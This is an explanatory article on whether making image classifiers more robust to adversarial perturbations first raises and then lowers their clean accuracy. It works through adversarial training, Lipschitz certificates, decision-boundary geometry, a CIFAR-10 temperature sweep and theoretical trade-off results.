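# Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers: does accuracy rise to a peak and then fall as decision surfaces flatten?

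## The proposed relationship between robustness and accuracy

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They are accurate, but a change too small for a person to notice can often switch the label. Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples, and they call a classifier robust if it still gives the right label after small changes. Researchers have disagreed since about 2018 about whether robustness helps or harms accuracy on unaltered images.

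According to an informal rise-then-fall hypothesis, making a fragile classifier more robust initially raises its accuracy on ordinary images. Past some threshold, accuracy drops because the surface that separates the classes has become too flat to respond to the image. The hypothesis has no recognised author, no general theorem supporting it, and no agreed definition of the curve's axes or the threshold.

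Teaching material and surveys describe simpler relationships. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 37 Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, teaches engineering students at Purdue University that more of one means less of the other. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, reports that some researchers believe the conflict is fundamental, while others believe that robustness and performance go together in some cases. The hypothesis would let both camps be right, one on each side of a peak, which may be part of its appeal but isn't evidence that it is true.

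### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

The argument for a rise in accuracy starts with a jagged classifier, one whose label flips back and forth between nearby images. Such a classifier may label every training photograph correctly and still misclassify a slightly different photograph of a dog it was trained on, because the new photograph falls in a small region assigned to the wrong class. Training that removes these regions should correct such mistakes, and accuracy on test images should rise because most of them are new pictures of familiar kinds of things.

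The argument that accuracy eventually falls is that decision surfaces can be flattened too much. Images of a cat and a small dog on the same sofa differ in limited ways, and a classifier whose answer stays the same under larger and larger changes will at some point ignore those differences too. A completely flat classifier gives every image the same answer.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, with a version trained to withstand small changes to an image. Both were tested on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The robust network correctly labelled 2,140 images (4.3%) that the standard one missed, but it missed 5,002 (10.0%) that the standard one got right. Its overall accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 76.15% for the standard network.

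Some of the standard network's errors look like products of a jagged decision surface. Trimming 2% from the image edges removed about a third of the 2,140 images from the group and brought in nearly as many others. Filtering out fine detail let the standard network label 31.8% of the group correctly. However, part of that recovery is automatic. The standard network got every image in the group wrong, so changing its answers can raise its accuracy on them but not lower it. Any two separately trained networks also disagree on some images, so robustness need not explain all 2,140 gains.

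### The quantities in the hypothesis

A neural network's score function computes one number per class for each image, and the network labels the image with the class that has the largest number (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The Bayes classifier is the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy for a given distribution of images and labels. Even its accuracy may be below 100%, because some images are ambiguous.

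Image files usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker or a training procedure may make to an image. What counts as large depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the change:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move up or down by 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range.
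- The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 0.5 lets one value move by half its range, or lets many values move by much less.

Both budgets are standard for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ℓ∞ 4/255 is standard for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses all three to compare published robust models with ordinary ones. Budgets in different norms can't be compared by their numbers alone. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and moving all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is therefore much tighter.

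Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images that are still labeled correctly. The measured figure is an upper estimate because an attack can miss a harmful change. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that most researchers in the field accept as a reliable test.

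Stability is how far an image can move before the predicted label changes. Chan writes it as a minimisation. With $f(x)$ for the predicted label of image $x$, and $\delta$ for the change,

$$s(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

This formula does not use the correct label, so a classifier that classifies a cat as a truck, and still does so under heavy distortion, counts as very stable on that image.

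The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the score function, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the scores fit the correct label $y_i$ less well. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step looks for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training. A larger ε trains the network to give one label to a larger neighbourhood around each training image, which is why people think of the procedure as smoothing.

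### The limiting case

A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly stable, because no change to an image can alter its answer. If cats and dogs are equally common, its clean accuracy is 50%. With ten balanced classes its accuracy would be 10%, and with ImageNet's thousand, 0.1%. Chan calls such a classifier "absolutely robust but useless". It is the extreme case of excessive insensitivity, which means keeping the same prediction when an image has changed enough to change its correct label.

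Only a constant classifier is totally stable. If a classifier assigns more than one label, some finite change to any image will change the label it gives. Making a working classifier totally stable would therefore reduce its accuracy to chance, so accuracy must fall at some point in the process.

Adversarial training can produce a completely flat decision surface, at least in a simple model. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) studies linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. For these, the worst allowed change to an input lowers the correct class's score by ε times the size of the weights. When ε is large enough, setting every weight to zero gives the lowest training loss. The score is then zero for every input, so the classifier cannot tell the classes apart.

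None of this shows that accuracy rises before it falls. Accuracy might decline from the first step towards stability, or it might stay level for a long stretch and then collapse. The level stretch is a serious possibility because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that many image datasets have a measurable class separation, the smallest distance between images of different classes. It showed that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for such datasets exists in principle. Accuracy and robustness must conflict only when the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images overlap, since no classifier can give two labels to the shared region, as *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out. For two images, the neighbourhoods overlap once ε exceeds half the distance between them.

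### Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Clean error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an allowed change can cause a misclassification. The identity holds because every image is either misclassified, classified correctly but within ε of the boundary, or classified correctly and farther away, and only images in the last group count towards robust accuracy.

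The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's benchmark has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, so its clean error is 6.4%, its boundary error is about 18.3%, and its robust error is about 24.7%.

Boundary error is never negative, so robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy. On a plot with robust accuracy on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical axis, every classifier lies on or above the diagonal. A classifier with 75% robust accuracy, for example, has at least 75% clean accuracy. The proposed curve therefore can't collapse to chance at the right-hand end of the plot. A constant classifier for ten balanced classes is near the bottom left, at 10% on both axes.

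Accuracy can fall as robustness rises. A 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example in which the inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The Bayes classifier labels every point correctly, but a perturbation of size ε can move any point across a boundary, so its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both. Real image classes are not packed this closely relative to the usual perturbation sizes, so the example proves that a conflict can exist, but not that one exists for photographs.

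### Choosing an axis and setting up a test

"Robustness" in the hypothesis could refer to at least four quantities, and accuracy may peak when plotted against one of them but not against another.

| Horizontal axis | What it records | Where a constant classifier sits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | The ε used in adversarial training | No fixed place, though a very large budget may produce one | It is a setting, and the trained network may turn out not to be robust |
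| Average distance to the decision boundary | Stability, averaged over images | At the most stable end | It ignores whether the labels are correct |
| Robust accuracy | Correct labels under attack at one chosen test budget | At chance | It cannot exceed clean accuracy |
| Lipschitz constant | The steepest slope of the score function: the largest ratio of change in output to change in input | At zero | Multiplying all scores by ten changes it and changes no label |

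The distance axis comes closest to the informal picture because it can extend to total stability. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) defines such a measure, which depends only on the shape of the decision regions, and treats preserving accuracy separately. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers on a version of the distance axis, measuring how large a change an attack needed to fool each one. Those classifiers differed in architecture, so a trend across them cannot show how one network's accuracy would change as it became more robust. The averages in Bunzel's benchmark cannot show this either. In those averages, adversarially trained models are 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of matching or similar architecture, depending on the dataset and budget.

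A proper test varies one setting, from ordinary training upwards, across a family of models with the same architecture and training data, and measures clean accuracy and robustness at each step. The hypothesis holds for that family if robustness increases throughout while clean accuracy rises to a peak between the two ends and then falls. It fails for that family if ordinary training gives the highest clean accuracy. The claim about flatness needs separate evidence, because accuracy could also fall from a lack of training data or network capacity. "Flat" is also ambiguous. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) notes that the loss of a Bayes classifier can be completely flat across inputs even though its label changes abruptly between classes.

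Results in *SORA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, show why accuracy and robustness both need to be measured. The paper compares four training methods on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. With the SORA method, clean accuracy falls from 87.9% to 79.9%, 72.2% and 67.7% as the budget increases. With MultiGrad, it rises from 73.5% to 74.9% between the last two budgets, a difference well within the variation between runs, while robust accuracy drops from 36.7% to zero. Anyone who plotted clean accuracy against training budget alone would therefore mistake the MultiGrad network trained at 16/255 for the most robust of its series. The comparison also starts at 4/255, so it could not detect a peak at a smaller budget.

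*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, 2022) proposes a candidate for the threshold, a limit called R\* that is computed from the dataset. On common image benchmarks, R\* was less than half the minimum distance between nearest neighbours in the data, and training with changes of size R\* or larger reduced both robustness and performance on new images. R\* could therefore mark a point by which harm has begun, but this result doesn't show whether accuracy rises below it.

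Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's linear model, which uses two Gaussian clusters of points instead of photographs, is the closest precise analogue of the whole hypothesis. When there is too much data for a linear classifier to separate the classes with the required margin, increasing the perturbation budget in ℓ∞ adversarial training first raises clean accuracy and then, past a threshold, lowers it. The threshold depends on the ratio of training examples to input dimensions. Under the ℓ2 norm and the same data condition, clean accuracy keeps rising with the budget until the weights reach zero.

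## Geometric analysis: what a flat surface does to a classifier's decisions

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's linear model becomes completely flat when all its weights reach zero. Working networks stop well short of that, so what matters in practice is what partial flattening does to their predictions. Researchers use "flat" for four different things:

- a score function whose class scores change slowly as the image changes, which means a small Lipschitz constant
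- a decision boundary that bends very little
- a loss that barely changes when the image changes
- a loss that barely changes when the network's weights change

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, give "decision surface" an exact meaning. Its height at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

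$$D(x)=F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x).$$

The height of the score function is positive where the network is right, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the boundary. The rise-then-fall hypothesis attributes the fall in accuracy to a surface that responds too little to the image, so it requires the score function to have a small slope, although a small slope alone is not enough. A straight boundary does not meet this requirement, since it can still run close to an image, and neither does flatness in the weights, which involves no change to the image.

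### Dividing every score by 100

Suppose a classifier takes a photograph's brightness, $x$, between 0 and 1, as its only input. It computes the score $g(x)=20(x-0.6)$ and labels the photograph "day" if the score is positive and "night" if it is negative. A photograph with brightness 0.7, whose correct label is "day", scores 2 and lies 0.1 from the boundary at 0.6. The table shows how dividing every score by 100 or multiplying it by 10 affects the results for this photograph. The loss is the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-g(x)})$.

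| | Divided by 100 | Original | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | 0.2 | 20 | 200 |
| Score at 0.7 | 0.02 | 2 | 20 |
| Prediction | day | day | day |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.683 | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| Steepness of the loss at 0.7 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.0000004 |

Dividing every class score by 100 makes the surface 100 times flatter but changes no prediction and no distance to the decision boundary, so clean accuracy, robust accuracy and stability stay the same. This is also true with a thousand classes, because the largest score is still the largest after all of them shrink by the same factor.

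The last row shows that flatness of the loss is yet another property. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the score function steeper but makes the loss at this photograph almost perfectly flat, because the classifier is now so confident that small changes in brightness barely change the loss.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use rescaling to argue for networks with a limited slope. An ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, usually unknown. Dividing its scores by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, are an exception because their slope has no upper limit. Ordinary training also tends to rescale networks upward. When Béthune and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the largest norm among its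 weight matrices grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed around 99%.

A small slope therefore causes insensitivity only when it is small compared with the gap between class scores. Suppose training requires a score of at least $m$ on "day" photographs and at most $-m$ on "night" ones. A function with slope at most $L$ can meet that requirement only if the two kinds of photograph are at least $2m/L$ apart. With $m=1$ and $L=20$, the required distance is 0.1. With $L=0.2$ it is 10, which is impossible when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The slope limit is harmful only because the minimum size of the scores is fixed separately.

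### Flatness in the weights

A popular idea in machine learning is that networks do better on new images when training ends in a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Some researchers have hoped that this flatness would also bring robustness.

In an early study, Yu and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, both with clean accuracy of roughly 90%. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 44.71% for the robust one. Their losses looked equally flat when plotted against changes in the weights, but when plotted against changes in the image, the ordinary network's loss formed a narrow, steep pit and the robust network's a wide basin.

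In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) compared many variants of adversarial training. They found that networks whose loss on attacked images varied less with the weights tended to have a lower loss on attacked test images. They warn that flatness of the loss on unattacked images can't be expected to track robustness. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Rescaling the weights of their baseline network changed this value from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness, so they measured flatness relative to the size of the weights instead.

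Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out why the connection is only partial. For one image, their measure of sharpness in the weights is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2 ,$$

where $w$ holds the last layer's weights, $\phi$ the features that enter that layer, and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives to class $j$. The middle factor vanishes when one probability approaches 1. A confident network therefore counts as flat whether or not it is right.

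Low sharpness provably limits how fast the loss can grow around an image, but the guaranteed radius levels off at a finite value as sharpness goes to zero. In attacks on a ResNet-18, tracked step by step, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then dropped almost to zero as the altered image entered a region where the network was confidently wrong.

In another experiment, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around each image, up to a point where it rose suddenly. Multiplying those weights by 50 also multiplies the slope of the scores by 50. The same scaling can therefore make the loss flatter with respect to the weights and the scores steeper with respect to the image, without changing any of the network's answers. Flatness in the weights, whatever its effect on training, is not the kind of flatness the hypothesis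 is about.

### Boundary curvature

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the curvature of a decision boundary using balls that touch it. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius found this way across the whole boundary. A flat boundary can be touched by arbitrarily large balls on both sides, so its curvature is zero. A boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$.

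They then prove that if curvature is low enough, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is roughly $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55, so an image only 0.1 from a nearly flat boundary would need random noise of length about 5.5 to cross it. The classifier would withstand ordinary noise but still fail against a tiny, well-aimed change, because even a perfectly flat boundary can lie very close to the data.

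In trained networks, straighter boundaries tend to be farther from the images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They measured curvature for 50 of the images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it straighter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the network's test accuracy did.

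Paiton and colleagues also found that an ordinary network's decision boundary is close to an image across a large, continuous range of directions, and that its distance grows smoothly as they add directions. They take this as evidence against adversarial examples being isolated or coming from sharp spikes in the boundary. This complicates the argument for the rise in accuracy, which assumes that wrong answers sit in small stray pockets. Robust training would then push back a broad, nearby boundary more than it would remove pockets. But they studied only images that the networks classified correctly, and the rise is supposed to come from correcting misclassified ones.

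Straightening the boundary between two classes could reduce accuracy even if the classifier still responds to changes in the image, because if the true border is curved, a straight boundary will put part of one class on the wrong side. Paiton and colleagues saw similar curvature in networks with different test accuracies, so curvature alone is a poor guide to a network's accuracy.

### The certificate

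Slope and score gap together give a guarantee. Let $g(x)$ be the score of a two-class network, positive for one class and negative for the other, with Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose a change $\delta$ turns a positive score into zero or less. The score has then fallen by at least $g(x)$. It can't have fallen by more than $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$g(x)\;\le\;|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;L\,\|\delta\| ,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{|g(x)|}{L}.$$

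The same argument works for negative scores. No change shorter than $|g(x)|/L$ can alter the prediction, and this distance is called the certificate. For the brightness classifier, the certificate is 2/20 = 0.1, which is the true distance to the boundary. Dividing the score by 100 gives 0.02/0.2, which is also 0.1.

With more than two classes, the gap between the best and second-best scores replaces $|g(x)|$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on slope-limited networks, gives the certificate under the ℓ2 norm as that gap divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because one score can fall while the other rises.

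A classifier can score the correct class well above the others and still be easy to fool if that lead shrinks quickly as the image changes. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard ResNet-56 gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it, an average slope of nearly 150. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 lost its lead far more slowly, and its certificate guaranteed that no change shorter than about 0.24 would alter its decision.

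A certificate can be much smaller than the real distance to the boundary, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, and one steep spot far from an image shrinks that image's certificate. Like stability, a certificate also doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, as Brau and colleagues point out.

### A slope limit does not restrict the boundary

Engineers can limit a network's slope by ensuring that no layer stretches distances, which gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many researchers believed that such networks must be less accurate, because a gently sloping surface seems unable to follow a complicated border.

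Béthune and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can reproduce any two-class boundary. The function scores each image by its distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving an image by some amount can't change this score by more than that amount, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the sign of the score matches the label on every image. A similar construction works for many classes. If there is any separation between the classes, some slope-limited function classifies every image correctly.

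The proof concerns functions, and a practical network might not be able to approximate all of them. Béthune and colleagues trained networks whose weight matrices preserve length. These networks were not guaranteed to approximate every such function, though the researchers knew of no function they had failed to approximate. Two experiments suggest that the networks are flexible enough. One network learned the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal outline. Another was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after the researchers had replaced every label with a random one. It reached 99.96% accuracy on its training images, which it could only do by memorising them.

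A second run on the random labels used a loss that rewards wide gaps. The network reached 99.8% training accuracy, and 91% of the training images kept their assigned label under any ℓ2 change up to 36/255. Accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance, and no method could have done better because random labels have no pattern to learn. The experiment still shows that a network can have a gentle slope and wide stable regions around its training images without having learned anything useful about other images, a distinction the hypothesis does not make.

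### The most accurate classifier and the most certifiable one

If slope-limited networks can draw any boundary, they can draw the Bayes classifier's, which gives the best possible accuracy. Béthune and colleagues show that the signed distance function of that boundary has certificates equal to the true distances to the boundary, and that no classifier with the same error has better ones. Nobody can construct this function for photographs, because nobody knows the Bayes classifier. The function is not flat, since its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere, the steepest the limit allows.

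Larger certificates are possible if accuracy is allowed to fall. Béthune and colleagues label the two classes $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ and define mean certifiable robustness as the average of $y\,g(x)$. A correctly classified image adds its certificate to the total, and a misclassified one subtracts it. They prove that the classifier maximising this average can have an error as close to one half as you like, even when the classes don't overlap.

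Their construction puts 20 blue points on a line at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 red points at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The goal is to make the average red score exceed the average blue score by as much as possible, with a slope of at most 1. Each red point is 3 units to the right of a blue partner, so the best possible result comes from raising the score by 3 from blue to red in every pair. The straight line $g(x)=x-T$ does this, where $T$ is the point at which the prediction switches from blue to red. But the prediction switches only once, so all the red points to the left of $T$ and all the blue points to the right are wrong. If $T$ falls between a blue point and its partner, 21 of the 40 points are right, which is 52.5%. Some other maximisers dip slightly between pairs and get 22 right. With more points, the accuracy of every maximiser approaches one half.

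A classifier that switches labels between every pair of neighbours labels all 40 points correctly. Its certificates are mostly 0.5, because neighbours such as a red point at 3 and a blue point at 4 are one unit apart, with the boundary midway between them. The straight line's certificates average 1.5. They are huge, and many are for wrong answers and count as negative, but those for correct answers slightly outweigh them.

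The straight line climbs in one direction at the steepest slope allowed, so it can't make the reversals that would separate each red point from the next blue one. It loses accuracy because it lacks these reversals, not because its slope is shallow.

### How the loss turns a slope limit into errors

Real training falls somewhere between these extremes, and a setting in the loss decides where. For a network with slope at most 1, Béthune and colleagues use the logistic loss with a "temperature" $\tau$:

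$$\ell_\tau(x,y)=\ln\!\left(1+e^{-\tau\,y\,g(x)}\right).$$

Only the product $\tau g(x)$ matters, so lowering $\tau$ has the same effect as keeping the usual loss and tightening the slope limit to $\tau$. Most software sets $\tau$ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues think this is partly why slope-limited networks got a reputation for low accuracy.

At a low temperature $\tau$, training gives correctly classified images almost as much weight as mistakes. Differentiating the loss shows that a small improvement in the score $y\,g(x)$ of a correct image at $y\,g(x)=1$ reduces the loss by $e^{-\tau}$ times as much as the same improvement for a misclassified image at $y\,g(x)=-1$. At $\tau=8$ this factor is 0.0003, so training concentrates almost entirely on the mistake. At $\tau=0.25$ it is 0.78, so nine such correct images together have seven times the weight of one mistake. If the slope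 limit prevents the network from improving the scores of both the nine correct images and the misclassified one, training will raise the nine scores further and leave the mistake uncorrected.

Béthune and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial problem in which each class has two clusters, one with 90% of the points and one with 10%. At high temperatures the network fits both clusters. At low temperatures it fits only the large one and treats the small one as noise. In photographs, the small cluster might be an uncommon breed of dog that looks rather like a cat. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss becomes a constant minus $\tau\,y\,g(x)/2$, so minimising it maximises mean certifiable robustness, which can result in poor accuracy.

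This is the clearest way that flattening reduces accuracy, and it depends on both the slope limit and the loss. With the same limit but a high temperature, training can focus on the network's rare mistakes. Without the limit, the network could cancel out a low temperature by scaling up all its scores.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Béthune and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, and repeated the series with smaller shares of the training images. The table is ordered from the loosest effective slope limit to the tightest, and all figures are in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius no smaller than the stated ℓ2 budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

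| Temperature τ | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Under attack, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Clean accuracy, a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 39.4 |

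With all the training data, clean accuracy has no peak and falls at every step of the sweep, by less than a point at first and then by four to six points each time. Stability, measured as the share of correctly labelled images that have a certificate of at least 36/255, rises throughout, from 49% to 91%.

Robust accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as $\tau$ decreases. Certified accuracy is highest at $\tau=2$ for a perturbation budget of 36/255 and at $\tau=0.5$ for a budget of 108/255. Below those temperatures, the network labels too few images correctly for the extra stability to compensate. Between $\tau=8$ and $\tau=2$, certified accuracy at the smaller budget rises by almost 14 points but accuracy under attack rises by only one, so much of the certified gain comes from better certificates rather than better resistance to attack.

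The results from the smaller training sets fit the hypothesis better, except that there is no peak with half the data. With a quarter of the data, clean accuracy rises from 55.5% to 57.0% as $\tau$ drops from 8 to 4, then falls as $\tau$ drops further. Certified accuracy at 36/255 also rises between $\tau=8$ and $\tau=4$. With 10%, 5% and 2% of the data, the best temperature is again 4 or 2, ahead of $\tau=8$ by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Each figure comes from one training run, so no single difference of this size means much, but the same pattern across the four smallest training sets is harder to dismiss.

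The sweep can't rule out a peak on the full data either. Its loosest setting still limits the slope, and clean accuracy had almost stopped rising there, so accuracy might fall at higher temperatures. An unconstrained network in the same experiment overfitted severely, with training accuracy far above its accuracy on new images.

At low temperatures, training and test accuracy were both poor and close together. The network was failing to fit even its training images, as one would expect if flattening were the cause. An experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, supports this explanation. Changing the temperature partway through training moved networks along the same curve of accuracy against mean certifiable robustness. Two networks that started at temperatures of 1 and 4 and finished at 2 reached 77.5% and 77.2% accuracy on held-out images, and gave the same answer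 on 93.5% of them. At the same temperature, larger networks had higher accuracy and higher certifiable robustness.

Researchers now use the temperature as a routine control. *LipSSD* (2026) applies it to networks that locate objects in pictures, where lower values again make networks less accurate and more robust. Brau and colleagues describe a version that divides the scores by the temperature, so high values, rather than low ones, reduce clean accuracy. *LiST* (2026) explicitly treats the temperature as a hidden Lipschitz constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets the slope limit directly and chooses 0.032 because accuracy has hardly dropped at that value.

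## Theorems with unlimited data: when robustness must cost accuracy

Béthune and colleagues' sweep used one small network trained on a fixed collection of photographs, so the slope limit, the network's size or a shortage of images may have lowered its accuracy. Theorists can rule out the last two causes by allowing any possible classifier and assuming full knowledge of the distribution of images and labels, which unlimited data would provide. Any accuracy still lost is then due to the robustness requirement.

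### The Bayes classifier as a ceiling

With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, ordinary training leads to the Bayes classifier, which by definition has the highest possible clean accuracy. Adding a robustness requirement can therefore only lower clean accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the initial rise predicted by the rise-then-fall hypothesis doesn't occur in this setting.

The same reasoning applies when robust accuracy is on the horizontal axis. Let $A(r)$ be the highest clean accuracy of any classifier whose robust accuracy, at a fixed test budget, is at least $r$. Raising $r$ can only rule out classifiers, so $A(r)$ never increases. If we plot clean accuracy against the training budget instead, it might dip and partly recover, but it never exceeds its value at a budget of zero.

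Accuracy can rise only if ordinary training leaves it below the ceiling. This may happen because there is too little data or because training finds poor weights. It may also happen with unlimited data, if researchers restrict the kind of classifier and train it on a substitute for accuracy. Nearly all training uses a substitute, such as the logistic loss, because accuracy changes in jumps and so can't guide small adjustments to the weights. An unrestricted classifier loses no accuracy this way, since minimising the logistic loss gives the same labels as the Bayes classifier. For a linear classifier, however, the boundary with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate one. A few badly misclassified points can pull the boundary away from its most accurate position, and a robustness requirement might push it back.

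Restricting the classifier to be linear cannot by itself make accuracy rise, because no linear classifier can improve on the most accurate one. Accuracy does rise and then fall in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's model, but that model combines a linear classifier with a substitute loss and has limited data relative to the number of input dimensions.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

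Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness must reduce accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

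With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$, the reliable feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.04 or −0.04, four standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average matches the label more than 99.99% of the time.

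An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta=0.08$ can move every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. Features centred on 0.04 are then centred on −0.04, exactly as they would be for the opposite class, so a classifier that relies on their average is almost always wrong. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

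No classifier of any kind can escape the conflict. Let $A$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error}=pA+(1-p)B.$$

Now let the attacker reverse the weak features of an input whose reliable feature is right. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would have got that other input wrong, which happens at rate $B$. By the same argument, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong reliable feature right at rate $A$. If the clean error is at most $\delta$, then, because $p$ is at least one half,

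$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, the multiplier is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

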